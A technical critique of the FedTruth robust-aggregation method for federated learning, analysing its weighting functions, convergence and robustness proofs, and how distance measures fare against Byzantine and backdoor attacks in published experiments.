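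With 1/p, the estimate moves a distance x towards the three colluders, who pull it with a total force of 3. Each of the seven honest clients pulls back with a force of x/√(r² + x²), since only part of its pull lies along the same line. The forces balance when 7x/√(r² + x²) = 3, which gives x = 0.47r. The table compares this shift with those for the simple average and −log p, in multiples of r.

| Colluders' distance from the honest average | Shift of the simple average | Shift with −log p | Shift with 1/p |
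|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 10r | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 100r | 30 | 17 | 0.47 |

The shift under 1/p doesn't depend on how far away the colluders are, as long as they are farther away than the shift itself. Their weight falls in proportion to their distance, so weight multiplied by distance stays constant, and so does the shift. This insensitivity to distance is the strength of the geometric median, but the colluders still have some influence.

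The first row shows the opposite ranking. When the colluders are as close to the honest average as the honest clients are, 1/p gives them 47% of the weight, compared with 34% under −log p and 30% in a simple average. Both functions give the colluders extra weight because their three updates coincide, so the estimate can move close to all of them at once, which it can't do with the seven scattered honest updates. 1/p is therefore a better choice than −log p against distant colluders, but a worse one against colluders who stay within the honest spread.

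Some newer rules also try to remove the constant shift. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a truncated-quadratic penalty intended to reduce the bias of two existing methods, centred clipping and the Huber rule. The penalty grows with the square of the distance up to a cutoff and then stays flat, so an update beyond the cutoff exerts no pull. The Huber penalty keeps rising in a straight line, so distant updates keep a constant pull, much as in the geometric median. Wang and colleagues report better robustness than competing methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Unlike FedTruth, their rule needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients. A flat penalty would also exclude any honest update beyond the cutoff, whereas FedTruth aims to use every honest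 contribution.

### The function behind the reported results

The conference version doesn't state which weighting function its experiments used and gives no link to code. The method description in the full version lists the same two options but doesn't specify one. This makes the experiments hard to reproduce, because three colluders can keep 17% of the weight or almost none depending on the function.

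The results of the conference version's boosting test on MNIST fit 1/p better than −log p, but they are only indirect evidence. One attacker among ten clients was enough to harm FedAvg, which gives each client about 10% of the weight when all have equal amounts of data. Three such attackers did not affect FedTruth. With −log p, three distant attackers would keep about 17% of the weight if their updates coincided, or about 12% if their updates were equally long and at right angles to one another. Both shares exceed the single attacker's 10% in FedAvg, although updates pointing in different directions would partly offset the extra weight. The evidence is also weak because the effect depends on the direction and size of the boosted updates as well, and the backdoor experiments may have used a different setting.

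### What the convergence argument establishes

Ebron and colleagues claim that a decreasing, differentiable g guarantees both convergence and convexity, meaning that the objective has no separate valleys in which a method could get stuck. The previous section's counterexample, 1 − p, reveals a mistake in their derivation. To find the best distance shares, they invert g′, the slope of g. They infer that this inverse exists if g is monotonic, but it exists only if g′ takes each value no more than once.

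The suggested functions avoid this problem, but, as the previous section showed, neither makes both steps of the loop minimise the stated objective with Euclidean distance. For example, in the ten-client case with −log p and three colluders, the stated objective is 9.3L at the simple average, and the loop lowers it to 7.4L before stopping. At the honest update, the objective would be only 3.3L, because the honest distances are zero and each colluder contributes 1.10L. The averaging step keeps the loop from reaching the honest update.

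The same case shows that the objective isn't convex in the shares and the estimate together, although it is convex in each when the other is fixed. The objective is 13.6L at the colluders' update and rises to about 13.8L on the way to the honest update before falling, so each group's update is a local minimum. Alternating between the shares and the estimate can therefore converge to the wrong update, even when each step is easy to solve.

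Li and colleagues' convergence proof for CRH avoids this mismatch by using squared distance, but convergence doesn't make the result robust. If we repeat the ten-client calculation with −log p and squared distances, the three colluders keep about 7% of the weight and still shift the estimate in proportion to L.

For 1/p with Euclidean distance, Pillutla and colleagues provide the objective that FedTruth's argument lacks. They assign each client an auxiliary number ηₖ and, with equal client weights, minimise the average of

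½ (dₖ²/ηₖ + ηₖ)

FedTruth's loop alternates between two exact minimisation steps. It sets each auxiliary number ηₖ to the distance dₖ while the estimate is fixed, then holds every ηₖ fixed and sets the estimate to the average weighted by 1/ηₖ. Setting ηₖ = dₖ reduces each term of the objective to dₖ, so the procedure minimises the average distance. The objective is jointly convex in the estimate and the ηₖ.

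RFA also keeps each ηₖ above a small floor, which replaces the sharp point of the distance function at zero with a smooth curve. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with this change, the excess over the minimum falls at least as fast as 1/t after t passes, apart from a small error due to the floor. Their proof would cover FedTruth with 1/p and Euclidean distance if FedTruth added the same floor. It doesn't cover −log p or other distance measures.

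### CRH, RobustFed and TDFL

With −log p as the weighting function, FedTruth's formulation differs from CRH only in notation, although Ebron and colleagues present it as more general than CRH, RobustFed and TDFL. In CRH, Li and colleagues give source k a weight wₖ and require e^(−w₁) + … + e^(−wₘ) to equal 1. If pₖ stands for e^(−wₖ), then wₖ is −log pₖ and the constraint becomes p₁ + … + pₘ = 1, as in FedTruth.

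The version of CRH that Li and colleagues used in their experiments would handle the colluders better because of two features that FedTruth lacks. First, it divides each source's error by the largest error instead of the sum of all errors, so the worst source has a ratio of 1 and a weight of −log 1 = 0. In the ten-client case, all three colluders tie for the largest distance, so the first pass removes them. Second, for numerical data it uses the weighted median instead of the weighted average. This also returns the honest update in the ten-client case, since the honest clients hold more than half of the weight. The colluders keep 17% when −log p is used with both the sum of distances and an average.

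Dividing by the largest error also has a weakness. One colluder could send an update at a distance of 1,000L in another direction, making the other two look harmless. If the server still used an average, those two would keep about 19% of the weight. This also works against −log p with FedTruth's normalisation, where two colluders with a distant third do slightly better than three together. It fails against 1/p in this example because the seven honest clients at one point still outnumber the other three.

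Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong (2022), in *RobustFed*, start from the median of each parameter, then alternate between a weighted average and reliability scores of −log p. They don't apply this average to the global model. Instead, the server multiplies each client's FedAvg contribution by the client's reliability score and adds up the results:

new w = w + r₁α₁δ₁ + … + rₘαₘδₘ

Here rₖ is the reliability score, αₖ is the client's share of the data and δₖ is its update with the opposite sign from FedTruth's.

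Ebron and colleagues are right that this can enlarge the updates, and they even understate the problem. If all clients have equal amounts of data, the factors rₖαₖ add up to the average of −log p over the clients, where p is a client's share of the total distance. Because these shares sum to 1, the average is at least the logarithm of the number of clients. Ten clients therefore have a total weight of at least 2.3 instead of 1, even when all are honest. The formula was already in the preprint of *RobustFed* (2021). Without an attack, RobustFed reached 99.0% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.3% for FedAvg, so either the larger steps did little harm there or the code normalised the weights.

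Ebron and colleagues also object that the formula uses reliability scores from the previous round. They base this on its superscripts, which pair scores from round t with updates from round t + 1, but the rest of the paper makes this reading doubtful. The algorithm computes the scores from the submitted updates. In one set of experiments, the server also picks ten clients at random from 100 in each round, so most would have no score from the round before. The superscripts may simply reflect the paper's habit of labelling an update by the model it leads to.

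Results from Tahmasebian and colleagues point to a more serious problem with the basic rule. The table gives accuracy in percent when the same ten clients take part in every round and three are malicious. The attackers either add large random noise to their updates or relabel one class as another in their training data. RobustFed+ is a variant that drops every client whose reliability is more than one standard deviation above or below the median.

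| Attack and dataset | FedAvg | Median | RobustFed | RobustFed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, MNIST | 11.35 | 98.18 | 91.35 | 98.21 |
| Noise, CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 55.01 | 44.64 | 59.66 |
| Relabelling, MNIST | 94.58 | 97.80 | 11.40 | 95.56 |
| Relabelling, CIFAR-10 | 51.37 | 41.34 | 10.0 | 52.34 |

Against noise, the basic rule does much better than FedAvg but worse than the coordinate-wise median. Against relabelling, its accuracy falls to about that of random guessing among ten classes, far below FedAvg's. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that the attackers received higher reliability scores than the honest clients. They think the attackers' updates dominated the estimate, which then made those updates look accurate.

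All the attackers relabelled their data in the same way, so their updates may also have been more alike than those of the honest clients. Such a group can gain weight, as the first row of the table of shifts shows, but under −log p its weight rises only from 30% to 34%. That can't explain the collapse on its own. The enlarged steps may have contributed.

RobustFed+ largely solves the problem by also treating unusually high reliability as suspicious. A third variant adds statistics from earlier rounds and gives the attackers scores close to zero. Ebron and colleagues discuss only the basic rule, although Tahmasebian and colleagues recommend the other two. FedTruth normalises its weights but has no comparable check for a malicious group whose updates are unusually close to the estimate.

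*TDFL* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) also starts from the objection that existing defences rely on additional datasets. Ebron and colleagues object that TDFL "simply" adopts the weighting function of CRH, but FedTruth does the same when it uses −log p. TDFL's clustering and clipping filters could even be an advantage with that function, because clipping limits L and therefore the damage that colluders can do with the weight they keep.

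## Which distance catches which attack

FedTruth's weighting function can only use differences that the distance measure detects. Ebron and colleagues tested five measures on the MNIST digits with three malicious clients out of ten, and each measure failed against at least one attack.

### Five measures

Let x be the estimated true update and y a client's update, each a vector of n numbers.

- Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them, √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²).
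- Manhattan distance adds up the differences without squaring them, |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|.
- Cosine distance is 1 − S, where S is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.
- Angular distance is arccos(S)/π, the angle between the vectors as a share of 180°.
- The mix, which the paper calls the custom distance, is half the angular distance plus half the Euclidean distance.

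The full version uses "angular distance" to mean 1 − S in its description of the method, but arccos(S)/π in its experiments.

A two-parameter model can show what each distance measure leaves out. Suppose the estimated true update is (1, 0) and a backdoor requires changing the second parameter.

| Update | Sender | Euclidean | Manhattan | Cosine | Angular | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | Attacker boosting an ordinary update | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |
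| (0.8, 0.6) | Attacker with an unboosted backdoor | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| (8, 6) | The same backdoor boosted by 10 | 9.22 | 13.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.71 |
| (1.5, −0.5) | Honest client with unusual data | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | Honest client with other unusual data | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Cosine and angular distance ignore length, so they put the boosted update (10, 0) at zero distance from the estimate. Euclidean and Manhattan distance put it far away, but they place the unboosted backdoor closer to the estimate than the honest client at (1.5, −0.5). Cosine and angular distance rank those two correctly. None of the five measures can distinguish the backdoor from the honest client at (0.8, −0.6), because the two updates are mirror images and equally far from the estimate.

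Spreading a change over many parameters can increase its Manhattan distance without increasing its Euclidean distance. If an attacker changes one parameter by 1, both distances are 1. If the attacker changes 10,000 parameters by 0.01 each, the Euclidean distance is still 1 but the Manhattan distance is 100. An attacker who keeps an update within a fixed Euclidean length can therefore still be noticeable by its Manhattan distance.

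Cosine and angular distance always rank clients in the same order but give them different weights. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. A client 10° from the estimate has a cosine distance of 0.015, and a client at 40° has 0.234, about 15 times as much. Their angular distances, 0.056 and 0.222, differ by a factor of 4. With 1/p as the weighting function, cosine distance therefore penalises the second client, relative to the first, almost four times as heavily as angular distance does.

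The mix of the two distances is sensitive to the scale of the updates, because angular distance never exceeds 1 while Euclidean distance depends on their size. If every update in the table were 100 times shorter, the unboosted backdoor's Euclidean distance would fall to 0.006 and its angular distance would stay at 0.20, so the mix would measure almost only direction. It would measure almost only length if the updates were 100 times longer. Ebron and colleagues describe no rescaling before they combine the two distances.

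### Boosting and random noise

The results of the Byzantine tests mostly matched the table. When the attackers multiplied their updates by 10, FedTruth converged with Euclidean and Manhattan distance but not with the two measures of direction. For example, if seven clients send (1, 0) and three send (10, 0), the cosine distance between the two groups is zero, so it can't be used to favor either one. A simple average of the ten updates is (3.7, 0), which moves the model almost four times as far as it should.

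The second attack adds random Gaussian noise to the attackers' models. Euclidean and Manhattan distance kept main-task accuracy above 90%, with or without boosting. The full version of the paper gives two accounts of the boosted test, which differ on the other measures. In one, accuracy was below 20% with both cosine and angular distance. In the other, it was about 5% with cosine and 30% with angular distance. Accuracy with the mix ended at roughly 40% or less in both accounts, but in one it exceeded 90% when FedTruth-layer used the mix. Ebron and colleagues attribute this to the finer granularity of handling layers separately.

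FedTruth argues that cosine and angular distance fail because noise changes an update's angle only slightly. This is true only if the noise is small compared with the update. In a model with many parameters, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any given update, so adding noise with ten times the update's magnitude turns the update by about 84°.

A more likely explanation is that the noise also changes the estimate's direction, because an update's direction affects only its weight and the server still averages the updates at full length. Suppose all honest clients send the same update of length 1 and three attackers add independent noise of length 10 to it. The simple average already contains more noise than honest signal, so its direction is closer to the noisy updates than it would be if all updates had the same length. With cosine distance and 1/p, the attackers' combined weight rises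 from 30% to about 35%, and the final estimate contains about twice as much noise as signal. With Euclidean distance, their weight falls towards zero.

### The conflicting results for the distributed backdoor

For backdoors, the comparison depends on the version of the paper. All versions test the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client plants a different piece of the trigger. In the third version of the preprint, from June 2025, Ebron and colleagues report that backdoor accuracy ends at 100% with Euclidean or Manhattan distance, meaning the model classifies all of the attacker's images as the attacker wants. With cosine distance, backdoor accuracy stays below 5%. The mix does poorly against both this attack and the Byzantine ones.

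The conference version and the March 2025 preprint also rank the measures of direction first, and both say that the mix unexpectedly failed to train the main task. But they add that the results for Euclidean and Manhattan distance "look good". Results in which the backdoor works every time aren't good for a defender, so the two descriptions can't both be right about the same experiment.

The June figures fit the geometry better, because an unboosted backdoor update may be no longer than an honest one. Another backdoor attack in the June version shows a similar gap between Euclidean and cosine distance. However, the attack settings may have changed between versions. For that other attack, the conference version allows image perturbations of up to 0.3 in ten steps, while the full version allows about 0.03 in four.

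Independent tests of the geometric median also give mixed results. *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested RFA, which FedTruth closely matches when it uses 1/p with Euclidean distance. About 40% of the clients in each round took part in the distributed backdoor. In the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, malicious clients keep their models within a fixed Euclidean distance of the global model. The edge-case version also trains on rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. The table compares backdoor accuracy, in percent, under RFA and FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits.

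| Attack | FedAvg, CIFAR-10 | RFA, CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, EMNIST | RFA, EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted replacement of the model | 64.80 | 25.56 | 96.00 | 6.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 90.44 | 57.69 | 94.13 | 1.39 |
| PGD | 14.44 | 52.56 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| Edge-case PGD | 55.10 | 65.31 | 96.00 | 97.00 |

On handwritten digits, Euclidean distance stopped the distributed backdoor almost completely, as the earlier FedTruth papers imply it can. On photographs, the backdoor still worked more than half the time. Using Euclidean distance could therefore produce the 100% in the June version, but would not always do so. In the PGD row, the geometric median left attackers with a much stronger backdoor on CIFAR-10 than plain averaging did.

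### Other backdoors, boosted and disguised

The appendix of the full version adds two backdoor attacks, each in three forms: unboosted (base), boosted by 10/3, and constrain-and-scale, which dilutes the poisoned update with an honest one before boosting. The table gives the final backdoor accuracy for the attack Ebron and colleagues call PGD.

| Measure | Base | Boosted | Constrain-and-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
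| Euclidean | close to 100% | close to 100% | below 5% |
| Manhattan | 80% | 40% | below 5% |
| Cosine | below 5% | below 5% | below 5% |
| Angular | below 20% | below 5% | near 100% |
| Mix | close to 100% | below 20% | near 100% |

Cosine distance is the only measure that works in all three columns. Its low backdoor figures come from models that did learn the main task, since accuracy on that task ended above 80% in every case except the base attack with angular distance or the mix.

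With Euclidean distance, the boosted backdoor worked nearly every time and the constrain-and-scale one hardly ever, which is harder to explain. Ebron and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance succeeds against constrain-and-scale because scaling makes the malicious updates easy to recognise by their length. But the boosted attack also scales its updates, without diluting them first. If the honest update is (1, 0) and the poisoned one is (0.8, 0.6), the boosted update is (2.67, 2), at a Euclidean distance of 2.60 from the honest one. The constrain-and-scale update is (3, 1), at a distance of 2.24. Boosting should therefore be at least as easy to counter with Euclidean distance.

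The gap between cosine and angular distance in the last column is also surprising, because both rank the clients identically. The steeper penalty under cosine distance could produce a gap, but below 5% versus almost 100% is a large difference for a change of scale to make. This suggests that small differences in weight can determine whether a backdoor survives many rounds of training.

In the edge-case attack, malicious clients add unusual handwritten digits from Swedish church records to their training data. Against the base form, final backdoor accuracy was below 15% with either Euclidean or cosine distance, except that FedTruth-layer with cosine distance only stayed below 30%. With boosting, backdoor accuracy was lowest with Euclidean distance, at 20%, and rose to 60% with cosine distance. Under constrain-and-scale, it was lowest with cosine distance, at 30%, and about 60% with Euclidean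 distance. The model learned the main task much more slowly with cosine distance, though its accuracy on that task eventually passed 80%.

Boosting made no difference to how well cosine distance worked in the PGD test but defeated it in the edge-case test. Ebron and colleagues think the edge-case updates have nearly the same angle as honest ones, so their extra length lets them dominate the global model. They say in the appendix that a boosted distributed backdoor has the same effect. The main text of the June version contradicts this, so it is unclear how well cosine distance handles that attack.

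Cosine distance has a further weakness if the attackers all send the same update. Suppose there are ten updates of length 1. Seven come from honest clients, each 45° from the honest average but in different directions, and three are identical updates from colluders, 60° from that average. The colluders are farther from that average than the honest clients, but the initial estimate includes their updates, so it lies 38° from them and 49° from each honest client. With cosine distance and 1/p, the colluders' combined weight rises from 30% to 41%, 55%, 74% and 92% over the first four passes, then approaches 100%. It settles at about 46% with angular distance and about 38% with Euclidean distance.

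The distributed backdoor may not expose this weakness, because its attackers train on different pieces of the trigger, so their updates probably differ. Attackers who all train on the same trigger, or submit copies of one update, would be a harder test.

### How generic the method is

Ebron and colleagues call FedTruth a "generic solution" against Byzantine and backdoor attacks. The formula is generic in that it accepts any distance measure, but the server must choose one before it knows which attack will come. In the June version, they use cosine distance for the backdoor tests and also find it ineffective against boosting and noise. The results against the two kinds of attack therefore come from different configurations of FedTruth, not one fixed defence.

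None of the five distance measures worked against every attack. Euclidean distance handled boosting and noise but let through the unboosted PGD attack and, according to the June account, the distributed backdoor. Cosine distance stopped both the PGD attack and the distributed backdoor but failed against boosting, noise and the boosted edge-case attack. Manhattan distance did better than Euclidean distance against PGD but still left backdoor accuracies of 80% and 40% in the first two forms.

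Running FedTruth twice, once with each kind of measure, would give the server two estimates and little basis for choosing between them. Different attackers can also act in the same round. One might send (10, 0) to enlarge the update while another sends (0.8, 0.6) to plant a backdoor, so neither length nor direction alone would reveal both.

### Giving every update the same length

One remedy is to give all the updates the same length before combining them. FLTrust does this by rescaling each one to the length of the server's own update. If that length is 1, (10, 0) becomes (1, 0) and (8, 6) becomes (0.8, 0.6).

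Suppose seven honest clients send (1, 0) and three attackers send (8, 6), where the second coordinate is the backdoor component. The simple average is (3.1, 1.8), which moves the model too far and has a large backdoor component. If the server first rescales every update to length 1, the average becomes (0.94, 0.18), which cuts the backdoor component by nine tenths even before any weighting by distance. The remaining 0.18 is what the attackers could have achieved without boosting their updates.

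Rescaling would also remove most of the conflict between the measures. For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measure the same difference in direction. FedTruth could then use cosine distance against backdoors without becoming vulnerable to boosting. The five settings that Ebron and colleagues compare don't include rescaling with cosine distance.

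FedTruth has no server update to set the common length, but it could use the median length of the clients' updates. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. But rescaling would remove any useful information in the lengths of honest updates. A client with rare data may need a long update, which rescaling would shorten. A client with little left to learn may send a very short update that is mostly chance variation, which rescaling would magnify. Clipping, as in FLAME, avoids the second problem because it never lengthens an update.

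### Putting several measures on a common scale

Huang and colleagues keep the information about length and combine it with direction. Their defence uses Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, and it works in four steps:

1. For each client, the server computes the Manhattan and Euclidean distances between the client's model and the global model, along with the cosine similarity of the two models.
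2. For each measure, it adds up the differences between that client's value and everyone else's. The three totals form a vector x′.
3. It combines the totals into one score, δ = √(x′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x′), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the totals across that round's clients.
4. It discards a fixed fraction of clients with the highest scores and applies FedAvg to the rest.

The third step, called whitening, puts the three totals on a common scale, which the FedTruth mix does not do. Suppose the totals vary independently, with standard deviations of 100, 1 and 0.01. A client with totals of 200, 2 and 0.02 then scores √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.46, with each measure counting equally. If two measures usually rise and fall together, the server also uses the covariance matrix to avoid counting the same evidence twice. It recomputes the matrix each round, so the weighting adapts to that round's clients.

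Huang and colleagues ran their defence on CIFAR-10 with each measure alone and in combination. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent.

| Measures | Boosted replacement | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 64.80 | 14.44 | 55.10 |
| Manhattan | 0.56 | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 0.56 | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 2.22 | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 1.11 | 28.63 | 67.35 |
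| Manhattan and cosine | 1.67 | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| Cosine and Euclidean | 0.56 | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| All three | 0.56 | 0.56 | 3.06 |

Any one measure used alone stops the boosted attack. Against PGD, however, each measure used alone is worse than no defence, probably because the server discards honest clients as outliers and keeps the attackers, who then have a larger share of the average. Only the three measures together work against all three attacks, with little loss of main-task accuracy (86.86%, compared with 87.14% for FedAvg under edge-case PGD).

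Whitening matters as much as the choice of measures. When Huang and colleagues divided each measure by its maximum instead of whitening, backdoor accuracy rose from 0.56% to 25.56% under PGD and from 3.06% to 62.24% under edge-case PGD. For the first two attacks, this simpler scaling gives the same results as Manhattan distance alone, to two decimal places. Either Manhattan distance determined every selection in those runs or the tables repeat some entries.

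These results don't transfer directly to FedTruth, partly because FedTruth uses cosine similarity to compare updates, while Huang and colleagues use it to compare whole models. One round usually changes a model only a little, so whole models point in almost the same direction whatever the clients did. For example, if the global model is (100, 0), the opposite changes (0, 1) and (0, −1) both produce models with a similarity of 0.99995 to it. This may be why cosine similarity did so badly on its own in Huang and colleagues' tests. The PGD attacks also differ, because Ebron and colleagues implement theirs with a software library that perturbs the training images, whereas the version in the table above restricts the models themselves.

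Huang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that Manhattan distance discriminates better than Euclidean distance. In spaces with many dimensions, the gap between the distances to the nearest and farthest of a set of random points tends to be small relative to the distances themselves. They show that the absolute gap grows with the square root of the number of dimensions under Manhattan distance but stays roughly constant under Euclidean distance.

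This argument is weak for FedTruth, which divides each distance by the sum of all distances, so only the relative gap affects the weights. If a point's coordinates vary independently, its typical Manhattan distance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions and its Euclidean distance with the square root, so the gap as a fraction of the distance shrinks at the same rate under both. The practical advantage of Manhattan distance against PGD more likely comes from its sensitivity to small changes spread over many parameters, which a limit on Euclidean length doesn't prevent.

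FedTruth could in principle use whitened measures, with δ or a similar score in place of the distance. This version would need at least four clients per round to invert the covariance matrix. It could still give every client some weight, whereas the method of Huang and colleagues discards a fraction of clients set in advance. *FedID*, whose abstract contains the same two objections to Euclidean distance and single measures, also uses several measures with weights that adapt to the round.

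### Direction and suspicious similarity

Later defences focus more on an update's direction, because its length is easy for attackers to control. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) looks for malicious clients by the alignment of their updates. Its threat model allows an attacker to add fake clients as well as take over real ones, so the attacker can easily submit many updates that point the same way.

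*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) treats close agreement between clients' models as evidence of an attack. In a test with three malicious clients among ten, pairs of malicious models were more alike than pairs of honest ones because the attackers were all training towards the same trigger. FedTruth instead gives a group of similar updates more weight, because the group pulls the estimate towards itself.

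In their defence, FeRA, the server also feeds 64 images to every client's model and to the global model, then compares the internal values just before the final classification. The differences from the global model varied less for backdoored models than for honest ones, with an average of 68% less spread along the five main directions of variation. Obioma and colleagues think this is because a backdoor has to map many different images to the same response.

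FeRA applies two filters. The first flags clients that combine unusually small and uniform changes, a low cosine similarity to the global model and a high similarity to some other client. To find boosting, the second divides the spread of each client's changes by the median spread and flags any ratio more than six median absolute deviations above the median ratio. For example, if seven clients have ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the median is 1.0 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1. The threshold is 1.6, so the filter flags only the last client. The server keeps a flagged client's update in the average but multiplies it by a reduction factor.

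In tests with non-iid data, Obioma and colleagues report an average backdoor accuracy of about 1.67%, with main-task accuracy within 1.5% of training without attackers. Their full evaluation covers six datasets and nine attacks. As in the defence by Huang and colleagues, the cosine similarities compare whole models, so that part of the first filter probably separates clients only weakly. Examining internal values adds information that none of FedTruth's five measures contains, but it requires the server to hold images. Obioma and colleagues found that these images needn't resemble the clients' data, so they are easier to obtain than the representative root dataset FLTrust needs.

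## How many honest clients the method needs

FedTruth can't withstand attackers who outnumber the honest clients in a round, whatever distance measure it uses. Ebron and colleagues assume that attackers can't compromise more than half of the clients the server selects in each round. Taken literally, this allows exactly half, but their robustness theorem requires fewer than half, which is the right condition. If five of ten clients collude and the clients within each group send identical updates, the loop with 1/p leaves the estimate at the simple average, which the colluders can move anywhere by boosting their update. The condition applies to every round separately, so an honest majority in the whole population isn't enough.

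The FedTruth paper also states that the majority must be "reliable and diverse", but it defines neither word. "Reliable" presumably means that the honest clients also send good updates. The diversity requirement probably comes from truth discovery, which works best when sources make independent errors. However, more diverse updates are also more spread out, and colluders can move the geometric median in proportion to that spread. The accuracy of the estimate therefore doesn't depend only on the number of honest clients.

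### Why a majority is necessary

Suppose five clients send 1 and the other five send −1. The right answer is 1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the other five are. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so a fixed rule returns the same result, which is off by at least 1 in one of the two cases. A wider gap between the two groups makes this unavoidable error larger.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya prove in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) that no deterministic method works if at least half of the clients are malicious, however large an error the server accepts. Their proof uses two clients, one of them malicious. The server has to come within a distance ε of the parameter that best fits the honest client's data. The malicious client acts exactly like an honest one whose best parameter is more than 2ε away, so the server can't tell which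 client is honest. No point lies within ε of both parameters, so any point the server picks is wrong for at least one of the clients, and that client could be the honest one. If the server chose a client at random, it would still be wrong half the time.

Favouring the smaller group doesn't help either. That rule would select the honest group when there are six attackers and four honest clients, but it would select the attackers when the numbers are reversed. To identify the honest group, the server needs other evidence, such as clean data, a record of the clients' past behaviour or reliable knowledge of what honest updates look like.

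### A definition of robustness

An honest majority makes robustness possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a single attacker can defeat FedAvg. To measure how well FedTruth resists a minority, Ebron and colleagues use a definition by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. Let F be a merging rule for n updates, x₁ to xₙ, and let f be the number of malicious clients. The rule is (f, λ)-resilient averaging if every set S of n − f clients satisfies

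‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · max ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with the maximum over all i and j in S

Here x̄_S is the simple average of the updates in S, and ‖ ‖ is Euclidean length. The maximum on the right is the diameter of S, the distance between the two updates farthest apart, so the result must lie within λ diameters of the set's average. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every set that could be the honest one.

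A smaller λ means a more robust rule. If the honest updates are all identical, their diameter is zero and the rule must return that same update, whatever the attackers send. The June 2025 preprint of FedTruth misprints the condition on λ as λ ≤ 0 instead of λ ≥ 0.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also prove that no rule can have a λ below f/(n − f). For example, suppose seven clients send 0 and three send 1. The seven could be the honest clients, so the rule must return 0. But the honest clients could also be the three that sent 1 and four of those that sent 0, with the other three zeros coming from attackers. The honest average is then 3/7 and the diameter is 1, so the rule is off by 3/7 of the diameter. If five clients send 0 and five send 1, by the same reasoning the rule must return both 0 and 1, so no λ can satisfy the definition. This is another way to prove the impossibility result.

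### The flaw in the proof

Ebron and colleagues state as a theorem that FedTruth is (f, 1)-resilient averaging whenever f < n/2. Their proof has four steps:

1. They write FedTruth's result as a weighted average, a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, with weights that sum to 1. The average of S is also a weighted average, with equal weights of 1/(n − f).
2. They rewrite the difference between the two as a weighted average of the differences xⱼ − xᵢ, where j can be any client and i is in S.
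3. The length of this average can't exceed the largest single distance, so the error is at most max ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ over all clients j and all i in S.
4. They replace this maximum with the maximum over pairs in which both clients are in S, "because S is an arbitrary set of size n − f".

The first three steps are correct, but the fourth reverses an inequality. A maximum over all clients is at least as large as a maximum over some of them, and it can be much larger. In the earlier five-client example, the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the attacker's is 10. Because S is arbitrary, the inequality must hold when S contains the four honest clients. The maximum in step 3 is then 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 and the maximum in step 4 is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2, so the proof requires 9.1 to be at most 0.2.

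The proof also assumes only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. It never uses FedTruth's weighting function, the distances or the condition f < n/2, so the same steps would "prove" that plain averaging is robust, as is a rule that gives the attacker all the weight. In the example, however, the plain average is 2.8, and its distance from the honest average is 1.8, nine times the honest diameter.

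Without the fourth step, the proof shows only that the error is at most the greatest distance between any client and a client in S. This bound holds for every weighted average, and an attacker can make that distance as large as they like.

The proof is faulty, and the theorem is also false for the settings that Ebron and colleagues suggest. With −log p, three colluders among ten clients keep about 17% of the weight when the honest updates are identical. The honest diameter is then zero but the estimate is still wrong, so no λ is large enough. The same problem occurs with cosine distance in the earlier random noise example, where the honest updates were also identical.

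### What the geometric median guarantees

FedTruth does have a guarantee of this kind when it uses 1/p with Euclidean distance, because it then computes the geometric median. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the geometric median is (f, λ)-resilient averaging for f < n/2, with

λ = 1 + (n − f)/√((n − 2f)n)

This value is always above 1. The table compares it with the lower bound and with minimum diameter averaging (MDA), a rule that averages the n − f updates with the smallest diameter.

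| Malicious clients among ten | Lower bound for any rule | MDA | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.34 |

MDA has the better guarantee, but a direct search has to examine every possible group of clients. There are 120 ways to leave out three of ten and about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to leave out 30 of 100.

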